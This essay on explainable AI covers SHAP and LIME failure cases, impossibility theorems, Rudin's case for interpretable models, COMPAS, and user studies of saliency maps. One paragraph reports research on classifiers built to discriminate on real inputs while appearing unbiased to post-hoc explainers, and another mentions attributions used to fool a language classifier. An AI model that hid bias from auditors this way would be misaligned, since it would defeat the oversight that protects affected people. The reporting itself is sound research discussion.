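This lender accepts people who have both a steady income and a clean record, accepts people who have neither, and rejects everyone else. The policy is absurd, but a model trained on bad data could learn something like it. As before, the four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average score is 1/2 for both lenders. For the applicant (1,1), SHAP needs these averages:

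| Features kept | Average of g | Average of f |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| income only | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| record only | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under g, income scores 1/4, as before. Under f, it adds nothing if it enters first and 1/2 if it enters second:

```
φ(income) for f = 1/2 × (1/2 − 1/2) + 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/4
```

The record also gets 1/4. Both lenders therefore give this applicant a prediction of 1, a base value of 1/2 and a score of 1/4 for each feature. But the two models respond very differently if the applicant's circumstances change:

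| Change | g | f |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| loses the steady income | 1/2 | 0 |
| loses the clean record | 1/2 | 0 |
| loses both | 0 | 1 |

The applicant can't tell from the score of 1/4 whether losing the income would halve the loan score or reduce it to zero. The applicant also can't conclude that losing both features would be worse than losing one. A friend with neither feature might read the explanation and decide to get a steady job, which would help at the first lender but lead to a rejection at the second. Together, the two scores establish only that the prediction is 1/2 above the average.

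LIME does slightly better here because users can check the fit of its linear model and see that it is poor for f. With the same settings as before, LIME gives each feature 0.46 for f, nearly the same as the 1/2 for g, but the linear model accounts for only about 35% of the weighted variation in f. SHAP scores add up to the prediction for both lenders, so checking the sum gives no such warning.

### Shapley values as a measure of importance

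In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) trace this kind of failure to additivity, one of the axioms from which game theorists derive the Shapley value. Under this axiom, if someone adds together two games with the same players, each player's score in the combined game must be the sum of that player's scores in the separate games. Without it, there would be other possible ways to divide the total. Kumar and colleagues think the sum of two games has no especially clear meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient".

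Additivity suits models that are sums, like g, but works badly for models that multiply their inputs. If the inputs are independent and each averages zero, the average output stays at 0 until the last feature is added, and every feature gets an equal share of the prediction. For inputs of 10, 0.1 and 2, the output is 2 and each feature scores 2/3, despite the large differences in size. The second lender's f is almost a model of this kind. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as −1, f is 1/2 plus half the product of the two features.

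A positive score also needn't mean that more of a feature would help. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one input,

```
score = 2 − (x − 1)²
```

where x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is 0. A person with x = 1 has a score of 2, the highest possible, and a Shapley value of +2. Seeing a large positive value for an above-average x, this person might try to raise x further, which would lower the score.

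Zero scores can mislead in the same way. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature that is relevant to a prediction and nonzero for one that is irrelevant. Suppose a third lender's model outputs 1 for an applicant with both a steady income and a clean record, 0 for one with only one of them, and 3 for one with neither. The average output is 1. For the applicant with both, income lowers the expected output by 1/2 if it enters first and raises it by 1/2 if it enters second, so its SHAP score is 0, and so is the record's. Both features are still relevant, because losing either one would lower the applicant's output from 1 to 0.

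When features are correlated, users also have to choose between two ways of filling in the missing ones, which Kumar and colleagues call a catch-22. The interventional version runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. If one input is the product of two others, for example, almost every altered copy breaks that rule. The model has learned little about such inputs, but its outputs on them still affect the explanation. Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building classifiers that made discriminatory predictions on realistic inputs and unbiased predictions on unrealistic ones.

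The conditional version uses only realistic combinations, but it can credit a feature that the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. It also depends on what counts as a separate feature. Suppose the second lender's database stores the repayment record twice. The decisions are the same as before, but the scores for the applicant with both features change:

| Columns in the explanation | Income | Record | Copy of record |
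|---|---|---|---|
| two | 1/4 | 1/4 | – |
| three | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Income now appears to matter twice as much as the record, even if one adds up the two copies. Kumar and colleagues point out that if a harmless-looking feature always matches a sensitive one, two fairness audits of the same model can report different scores for the sensitive feature, depending on whether they include both features. An auditor who knows that one feature causes the other could give the cause all the credit, but the explanation would then depend on the auditor's causal knowledge as well as the model.

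*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls the adoption of Shapley values in explainable AI a prime example of a provable lack of rigour, and favours methods based on formal logic. The counterexamples show that several natural ways of reading a Shapley value are invalid, but not how often those readings fail.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

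Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result. It covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background data.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.

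SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties (for Integrated Gradients, the background data are usually a single baseline).

In their set-up, a user wants to know how the model responds when one feature changes by at most δ and the others stay the same. The user has two possibilities in mind, for instance that the loan score rises with income or that it falls, and has to choose between them by looking only at the attribution. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin will recognise a rising model half the time and a falling model half the time. Someone who always answers "rising" will be right about every rising model and wrong about every falling one. In both cases the two success rates add up to 1. The theorem is that no way of reading the scores can guarantee anything better:

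```
(worst success rate on rising models) + (worst success rate on falling models) ≤ 1
```

The same holds for any other pair of behaviours under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the applicant's value, and at least one training example in the background data must lie outside the range of change. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either behaviour near the applicant with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks with ReLU units can do this.

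The proof works by altering the model far from the applicant. With a single feature, any complete method gives that feature the prediction minus the average. Suppose two models both give a loan score of 0.6 to an applicant who earns 50,000 euros, but around that income one model's score rises and the other's falls. Adjusting the scores of people who earn 10,000 or 90,000 can bring both models' averages to 0.4. Income then gets +0.2 from both, so the applicant can't tell from the attribution which model is in use. This failure occurs near the applicant's own income, whereas Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem guarantees a failure only in some neighbourhood.

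The gradient avoids this particular problem because it doesn't depend on what the model does far from the input being explained. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient perfectly separates models that are sensitive to a feature from models that aren't.

They also criticise a study of cancer trials for concluding from Shapley values close to zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, since it requires features with more than a few possible values and a trial either applies a rule or doesn't. But the third lender's zeros show that the inference is unsafe for yes-or-no features too.

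The theorem is about the worst case, so SHAP could still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues first tested this on very simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagreed with the direction of the slope for 25% to 50% of the models. That is better than chance, but poor for functions this simple.

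They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, including one of credit approvals, and three were collections of small images. To find the true effect of a feature, they made 20 copies of an input with that feature shifted by up to a tenth of its range. They used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME did much better than chance on some of the tables, but no method did on images.

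Bilodeau and colleagues recognise that these tasks favour local methods, so SHAP's poor results are unsurprising. The results still matter because people use SHAP for such tasks, for example to advise someone on how to get a better score.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest skipping the attribution and running the model on altered inputs. Suppose that the smallest effect worth finding is ε and that the model's slope is never more than L. For one feature, the chance that n random changes of up to δ reveal an effect is

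```
1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ
```

and there are no false alarms. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each try has a 40% chance of success, and five tries have a 92% chance. The cost rises steeply when several features vary together. To detect whether a model reacts to a watermark of ten pixels, a user needs roughly 20,000 runs for a chance of 90%. And even this method requires outside knowledge about the model, namely the limit on its slope.

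### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues study whether a user can learn anything about a model's other predictions from the explanation of one. They released their paper in September 2025 as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* and gave the November 2026 revision a milder title, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with all the functions the model could be, given what the user already knows. They narrow these first to the functions that make the same prediction for the input in question, then to those that would also get the same explanation.

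The explanation is non-trivial if the last step removes at least one function. This is a low bar, since removing one function out of infinitely many may teach the user nothing. So they call an explanation informative only if the remaining functions are less flexible as a group than they were before the explanation. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity:

```
R = average of [ max over h in the class of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]
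```

Suppose we draw n inputs xᵢ at random, give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by coin toss, and find the function h in the class that matches the labels best. A very flexible class can match almost any labels. If the functions consistent with the explanation can match them as well as the whole class can, the explanation hasn't restricted how the model might behave on other inputs.

If a user knows only that a lender uses either f or g, the SHAP scores for the applicant (1,1) are trivial because they are consistent with both. The explanation "the score is 0.7 because the model returned 0.7" is also trivial, even though it is perfectly faithful to the model, so faithfulness alone doesn't make an explanation useful.

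Their results for four kinds of explanation follow the same pattern. (An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 30,000 and no defaults", under which the prediction nearly always stays the same.)

| Explanation | Not informative if the model may be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with bounded slope and curvature |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
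| Anchor | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual | any differentiable function | a function with bounded slope |

The negative result for gradients has a short proof. None of the n random inputs will fall exactly on the applicant, so some small region around the applicant contains none of them. Within that region, one can bend any function until its gradient at the applicant matches the explanation, without changing its value at any of the n inputs. The same argument works for functions that are almost linear but have tiny, steep wiggles, and even for functions with a limit on their slope, as long as the slope can change arbitrarily fast.

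A limit on curvature blocks this trick. If the slope can change by at most β per unit of distance, then for any nearby input y

```
| h(y) − h(x) − slope at x × (y − x) |  ≤  (β/2) × (y − x)²
```

With a slope of 2 and β = 1, moving the input by 0.1 must change the output by 0.2, give or take 0.005. The user can now use the gradient to bound the output at other inputs, though the bound loosens with distance.

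SHAP is harder to analyse because it depends on the model's behaviour over the whole population. With ten features, though, the explanation provides only ten equations about 1,023 unknown averages, one for each non-trivial choice of which features to keep. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore fit any labels on the n random inputs with tiny leaves, then adjust its values elsewhere until the SHAP scores come out as required. A shallow tree can't, because the SHAP scores and the prediction together determine what its average must be, and once it has used all its leaves to fit the labels, it has little room left to adjust that average.

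This positive result is limited. The argument uses only the sum of the SHAP scores, so it would still work if the user were told the model's average prediction instead. SHAP can also give two different shallow trees the same scores. Both f and g are trees of depth two that check income and then the record, and their scores for (1,1) are identical. Günther and colleagues say that their definition doesn't identify what an informative explanation reveals, or how a person could extract it.

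The negative result has limits too, since an uninformative explanation can be correct. For a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, SHAP recovers exactly how far each function's value is above or below its average. Günther and colleagues prove that these scores are uninformative if the separate functions can be trees of any depth, because a function's value at one income doesn't constrain its value at another. The scores therefore correctly show a borrower how this prediction breaks down, but not what would happen at a higher income.

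### Adding guarantees to explanations

Günther and colleagues propose that developers accompany an explanation with further information, such as a specific way in which the model is simple or a guarantee that the explanation is locally stable. Such a guarantee limits how fast the explanation can change between inputs within a given radius of the applicant. With this guarantee, gradients become informative even for functions whose only known limit is on their slope. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives a similar result for SHAP, with the caveat that SHAP values are stable only if the model is, and users normally have no guarantee of that. In one of its examples, people of almost the same age have SHAP values with opposite signs.

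*Verified SHAP* (2026) calculates provable bounds on the exact SHAP values of a neural network, which removes doubts about approximation error. But a guarantee about the scores is not enough, because f and g both have an exact score of 1/4 for each feature.

Ulrike von Luxburg, who jointly supervised the work by Günther and colleagues, is due to present it in an invited talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in Paris on 9 December 2026. In her abstract, she questions the use of post-hoc explanations for complex models in a legal context, with the European AI Act in mind, and suggests "augmenting explanations with concrete, valid interpretations". Developers would have to show that an interpretation is valid for their model, which may be as hard as the original problem for a large neural network.

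### SHAP as a tool for exploration

Christoph Molnar calls SHAP the "Swiss army knife of machine learning interpretability" on the Leanpub page for his book *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*. He gives debugging as one reason to want interpretable models, and says that people can study a model's overall behaviour by combining many individual explanations. The book has chapters on correlated features and on SHAP's limitations. Even Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values might help guide an investigation, though they doubt that people can use them to directly answer specific questions, such as whether a model has an inappropriate bias.

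This defence is largely compatible with the theorems, which concern a user who sees the scores for one input and can't run the model. Developers can look at thousands of explanations and test whatever seems odd. Four explanations are enough to tell the two lenders apart. Under g, a steady income always scores +1/4. Under f, it scores +1/4 for applicants with a clean record and −1/4 for those without one, so a plot of the SHAP scores for income would show two separate groups. But the developer has to look at the individual points, because the average score for income under f is zero both for applicants with a steady income and for those without one, even though changing a person's income always reverses the decision.

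SHAP can also prove that a model uses a feature, which is useful for debugging. The interventional version always gives zero to a feature that never affects the output. If a patient's identity number has an exact score other than zero, the model must be using that number for at least some inputs, though possibly only unrealistic ones. A score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, as the third lender shows.

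The argument that real models are too simple for the negative theorems to matter is less convincing. The positive result for SHAP covers a single shallow tree, while the boosted-tree models that companies commonly use add up the outputs of many. If a model can add up any number of trees that each split once, it can reproduce the sums of deep one-feature trees for which Günther and colleagues found SHAP uninformative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested small networks trained in the ordinary way, not functions built to defeat SHAP.

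A SHAP score gives a developer a reason to test the model further. If the score is misleading, the developer wastes a test or misses a fault. A rejected borrower usually gets one explanation and cannot run the lender's model on an altered application to check it.

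## Should high-stakes decisions use black boxes with explanations at all?

A rejected borrower would not need a post-hoc explanation if the lender's model were simple enough to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should use such models instead of explaining black boxes. She posted the paper in November 2018, three months before Molnar released the first finished version of his textbook. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in May 2019.

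One of her examples is a list of grounds for refusing a loan, any one of which is enough:

```
refuse if   the credit history is too short and any past account went badly
       or   four or more past accounts went badly
       or   a payment is recently overdue and a large share of accounts have overdue payments
```

The full list could run to hundreds of lines, but a rejected borrower needs to see only one that applies. That line is a real reason for the decision, not an estimate of one. The borrower may still not know how to get the loan, because another line could also apply and keep the application rejected.

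### The disputed trade-off

People usually defend black boxes by saying that they are more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She criticises a graph in DARPA's 2016 call for proposals that shows the most explainable methods as the least accurate. The graph was not based on data, and neither axis had numbers. She also questions which methods could fairly be compared to produce it, since comparing CART, a decision tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 would reveal little about how good an interpretable model can be. DARPA marked a version of the graph "notional", so it may never have meant the graph as a measurement, but the graph still gave newcomers a reason not to try an interpretable model first.

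Rudin wrote that all the recent reviews she knew implied that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability generally occurs, and that none of them recognised the "chasm" between an interpretable model and an explained black box. The second complaint seems too strong, since Guidotti and colleagues and Adadi and Berrada had both given interpretable models their own category in 2018. But Guidotti and colleagues presented them as one option among four and did not advise readers to start there. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) does recommend starting with linear models and decision trees, and measuring how much accuracy each increase in complexity adds.

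Rudin's view came from work on New York's electricity grid, where her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions. The records included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable data from the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. But the power engineers could read the simple models, so they noticed errors in the data and helped the team correct them. The next models were more accurate. A benchmark on a fixed dataset does not measure this gain. This is only one project, though, and the engineers might have found some of the same errors from explanations of a black box.

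### Wrong explanations and empty ones

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the black box completely would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

This argument works for an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, such as a short list of rules fitted to a black box. It works less well for attributions, because a gradient or an exact SHAP value can be correct and still reveal little about a complex model. People make mistakes when they infer more from these values than the values show.

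Rudin's main example of such a misreading concerns COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted its own model to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Black defendants had higher scores even after ProPublica adjusted for age and criminal history, so it concluded that COMPAS was biased. However, ProPublica had modelled the score as changing linearly with age.

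Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to recover the real effect of age on COMPAS scores by plotting the scores against age and looking at the lowest score for each age. People with these lowest scores often had no criminal record, so little except age should have affected their scores. The lowest raw scores fell by 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. A straight line fitted to such a curve is too low for the youngest defendants. If a large share of them are black, the fitted model can attribute an effect of age to race. After subtracting the curve, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. They acknowledge that only the company could confirm their assumptions.

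An explanation can also be accurate but incomplete. Rudin shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heat maps, one marking the evidence for a husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. They may correctly mark the pixels the network used, but they don't show how it used them. Rudin objects to publishing only the map for the correct class. A viewer who sees the dog's face highlighted as evidence for "husky" has no reason to suspect that the map for "flute" highlights it too. One photograph can't show how common the problem is, but Nie and colleagues had already found that Guided Backpropagation produces nearly the same map for every class.

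### COMPAS beside three rules

COMPAS also appears in Rudin's best-known comparison. She helped develop CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm that learns short lists of rules from data. For the Florida defendants it produced this model:

```
if       age 18–20 and male                    predict arrest within two years
else if  age 21–23 and 2–3 prior offences      predict arrest
else if  more than 3 prior offences            predict arrest
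else                                           predict no arrest
```

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

```
(share of training cases the list gets wrong)  +  λ × (number of rules)
```

If λ is 0.005, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error by at least half a percentage point. CORELS proves that no other list built from the same conditions does better. On the Florida data this took less than a minute, because the algorithm can rule out large groups of lists without trying every list in them.

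*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares these rule lists with COMPAS on 6,907 defendants. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, but results typically varied by almost two points across different parts of the data. Eight other algorithms, including random forests, did about as well. None of these methods is very accurate. About 46% of the defendants faced a new charge within two years, so predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important problem in the two-year data, which may affect both figures.

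The comparison suggests that the courts gained no accuracy from a secret formula. It doesn't suggest that judges should rely on three rules, and the CORELS paper says it doesn't advocate using these lists. Like COMPAS, the rules wrongly flag black defendants more often than white ones. With the rules, though, anyone can see a likely reason, because they depend on age and past offences, and the black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more recorded crimes, 4.4 on average against 2.6.

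COMPAS is an awkward example for Rudin's wider argument, because she believes people could understand the model if the company didn't keep it secret. Defendants also didn't get a post-hoc explanation of their scores. The case therefore counts more against secret formulas than against complex models with explanations.

Secrecy causes a further problem when a judge knows something that the score leaves out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. Even a judge who does know can't tell how far to adjust the score. Rudin's alternative is a points system that another algorithm learned from data. It adds one point for an age of 18 to 24, subtracts one for an age of 40 or more, and adds one for each of three facts about past arrests. A total of 1 means a 50% risk of arrest within three years, and 2 means 73.1%. A judge who believes that a drug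 treatment programme offsets the risk of being young could take off one point and look up the new risk. The judge would still be guessing the programme's effect, but could see how the guess changed the estimate. The owner of a complex model could solve part of the problem by publishing its list of inputs.

Rudin's last objection concerns mistakes in long forms. COMPAS, she writes, requires more than 130 factors, and people enter them by hand. If 1% of entries are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a form contains at least one is

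```
1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73
```

Almost three forms in four would contain a mistake. But the number 130 is in dispute. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the 137 items measure a defendant's needs and that the risk assessment has only six inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, accept that the score for violent crime uses at most 26 of the 137. The two smaller numbers may be compatible, since COMPAS first combines groups of answers into subscales. The choice makes a large difference:

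| Entries | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 130 (Rudin's figure) | 73% |
| 26 (upper limit for the violence score) | 23% |
| 6 (equivant's figure) | 6% |
| 3 (age, sex and prior offences, as in CORELS) | 3% |

The 1% rate is hypothetical, and many errors would barely change a score. In a short model each entry matters more, so a wrong count of prior offences could reverse the CORELS prediction. According to the CORELS paper, courts have also miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment, a short published score with nine factors, in serious criminal cases. But a defendant's lawyer can redo the sum because the score is public.

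### How accurate are interpretable models?

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and several colleagues entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report these accuracies on the competition's data:

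| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model (the interpretable entry) | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Random forest | 69.7% |

The margins of error are about two or three points, so the order means little. A single decision tree with seven leaves also reached about 72%. The borrowers in this dataset seem to have been unusually hard to predict, which leaves little for a complex model to learn.

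Broader comparisons are mixed. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods* cites a much older result by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining difference might still matter to a bank with millions of customers. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results, as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. It also reports that boosted trees generally beat neural networks on tabular data, so an additive model that matches a neural network may still be less accurate than boosted trees.

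Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines, a modern kind of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best for yes-or-no predictions, so a poor result from one interpretable method doesn't show that a problem needs a black box. Methods that aim for very short models took much longer to train. The study compared interpretable methods only with one another, so it doesn't show how they compare with black boxes, though Billa and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of additive models as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

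Leaderboards that compare interpretable models with black boxes favour the black boxes. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a summary of such results, puts the EBM about 160 Elo points behind LightGBM, a boosted-tree program. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a 160-point gap means that the lower-rated side should win about 28% of the time. The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, large networks trained in advance so that they can make predictions for a new table straight away. Kalelioğlu (2026), *Tabular Models Benchmark*, which covers 19 datasets, rates the best of them at 1,503, LightGBM at 673 and logistic regression at 554. At those ratings, the foundation model should beat logistic regression almost every time.

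Elo ratings show how often a model wins but not by how much. A model that is always 0.1 percentage points better gets the same rating as one that is always ten points better, and a lender might give up 0.1 points for a model that its staff can read. Still, such regular wins are hard to reconcile with Rudin's 2018 statement that algorithms perform about equally well on most tables with meaningful features. A developer now has to measure the difference for each problem.

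Some researchers are trying to close the gap by building neural networks that people can interpret. *XNNTab* (2025) describes one that matched the boosted-tree program XGBoost on two datasets and did slightly worse on a third. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a similar attempt for foundation models.

Rudin accepts that deep networks have a clear lead on images and text. She thinks developers can still make image models partly readable, and describes a bird-recognition network that learns typical parts from its training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to score each species. Since the similarities produce the score, they are not a post-hoc explanation. Rudin reports about the same accuracy as the ordinary networks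 her colleagues built these models from, though training is harder. But an ordinary deep network still processes the photograph before the comparison, so a user can see that the model treats two throats as similar, but not why.

*Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), INFORMS's account of a lecture by Rudin, gives a later example from breast cancer screening. Her team studied a black box that predicts cancer years in advance from mammograms and found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. They then built a much simpler model that compares the two sides explicitly and performs "nearly as well". A hospital would want to know how many more cancers the simpler model misses. The example also shows that studying a black box can help researchers replace it.

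### Why many models can be equally good

Rudin attributes the FICO result to the Rashomon effect, in which very different models can predict the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect in 2001 after a film about conflicting accounts of one murder. The Rashomon set contains all the models whose accuracy is close to the best. Rudin and colleagues show a Rashomon set of 1,365 small decision trees for the COMPAS data.

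They argue that noise in the outcomes makes the set of near-best models larger. Two borrowers with identical records may turn out differently because one of them falls ill, and no model that uses only the records can predict both outcomes correctly. A complex model tends to fit such chance differences in its training data and then does badly on new cases. The developer then chooses from a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class is close to the best. If each complex model also has a simple one near it, a large set of good complex models will include some simple ones. That condition can fail, because some complicated patterns have no simple approximation.

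Photographs are different because their labels contain little noise. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so a complex model can keep improving by learning finer distinctions. A black box's outputs contain no noise either, so a simple model that imitates them as a post-hoc explanation has to reproduce every quirk, even those that don't help to predict anything. A simple model trained directly on loan records may therefore predict defaults as well as the black box does, even though no simple model can imitate the black box closely.

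Breiman believed that accurate models generally have to be complex. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), replied that one of his readable scorecards had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called the result an exception. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) sides with Hoadley. She suggests that Breiman saw a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity because the simple models he had in mind were linear models and CART trees, and computers in his day could not search for better ones. She limits her claim to problems with noisy outcomes and says that extremely complex networks dominate vision and language.

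*Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), however, calls the Rashomon effect a central challenge, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) connects it with arbitrary decisions. If two equally accurate models disagree about an applicant, the outcome depends on which one the lender happened to pick. A readable model lets the applicant see the rule, but the lender would have been equally justified in picking another.

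### Auditors, misleading curves and language models

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, governments should ban a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She recognises that companies profit from secrecy and would lose income under the stronger rule. Without such rules, regulators and journalists have to examine models that others have chosen and kept secret.

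Her own study of COMPAS shows how hard this is. Rudin and colleagues had none of the answers to the 12 questions about work and education or the 10 about drug use, and they could not run COMPAS on altered cases, which LIME and SHAP require. Auditors of a secret model need access to it before the choice of explanation method matters. Once they have access, post-hoc methods may help them find faults. Rudin grants this in passing when she writes that even an explainable model would have revealed that a neural network was relying on the word "portable" printed on chest X-rays.

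Readable models can mislead people too. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) describes an additive model whose curve for race is flat, which suggests that race has no effect. But the training procedure favours using few features, so the model captures racial bias through postcodes instead. Someone who checks only the curve for race would wrongly conclude that the model is unbiased. In the FICO models, one feature measures how much of their available credit people are using. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled this feature, logistic regression's error rose by 23%, while the additive model's did not change. A reader could understand either model perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion about whether heavy borrowing predicts default.

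Some models that researchers call interpretable are also hard to read in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, observes that explainable boosting machines (EBMs) can learn graphs for pairs of features that are too irregular for experts to check against what they know. Koike therefore forces each graph into a simple bell shape. On six datasets, the resulting models performed as well as ordinary additive models and almost as well as those that use pairs, so making the graphs more readable may have slightly reduced accuracy.

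Rudin has never asked for a ban on all black boxes. In the 2026 AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she accepts them for advertising and for tasks where a person can correct the result, such as outlining organs on a scan. Her 2024 paper also makes an exception where building an interpretable model is impractical.

Large language models fall under that exception. No inherently interpretable model can match them at reading a medical file or a legal brief, and Rudin says in the interview that researchers have "no idea" how to make them interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. A hospital could still keep a language model out of the final decision by using it only to extract facts from a patient's notes, which staff would then check and enter into a readable score. This works only if staff do check the facts, and if the decision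 depends on facts that can be recorded on a form.

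## Do these explanations help people find a model's mistakes?

An explanation can be faithful to a model without being useful to anyone. A heat map might mark exactly the pixels a network used and still not help a doctor judge the network's diagnosis. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. An arrow that a colleague draws on the scan might help the doctor a great deal, though it has nothing to do with the network. To measure usefulness, researchers have to give people a task and compare how well they do with and without an explanation. In some studies, people look for a systematic fault, such as a shortcut the model learned from its training data. In others, they decide whether to accept a single prediction.

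DARPA's programme paid for many such tests. Before it ended in 2021, its teams tested their systems on more than 10,000 people, most of them online and unsupervised. DARPA reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and explanations that took a lot of effort to read could make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. That last result is encouraging, but the teams used different systems, tasks and measures, so the programme produced no overall effect size. Most of the systems also didn't use LIME, SHAP or saliency maps.

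### Shortcuts that explanations exposed

Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, reported an early success with it. Many more students suspected that the wolf classifier was relying on snow after they saw LIME's explanations. But the researchers had planted that shortcut themselves, and they had no comparison group of students who looked at the classifier's predictions a second time without LIME.

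In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They drew heat maps for a classifier trained on a standard collection of photographs, then sorted the maps into groups by computer. In one group of horse pictures, the maps highlighted a line of text near the edge naming the photograph's source. Many of the collection's horse pictures carried this tag. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the tag was removed, and it labelled a picture of a car as a horse when the tag was pasted onto it.

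In 2020 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee, a co-inventor of SHAP, studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Heat maps of the networks' decisions often highlighted markers at the edges of the image instead of the lungs, and the networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Attributions have also helped people attack a model. In 2022 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues showed that scores for individual words could help people find texts that fooled a language classifier, though this took a lot of human effort.

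In the horse and COVID-19 cases, the heat maps led the researchers to suspect a problem, which they confirmed by altering the pictures or testing the networks on new ones. They also knew enough about photographs and X-rays to recognise the highlighted text as irrelevant.

### Faults that nobody has described in advance

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of saliency map, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

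| Saliency map | Median for a sound model | Median for a model that relies on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

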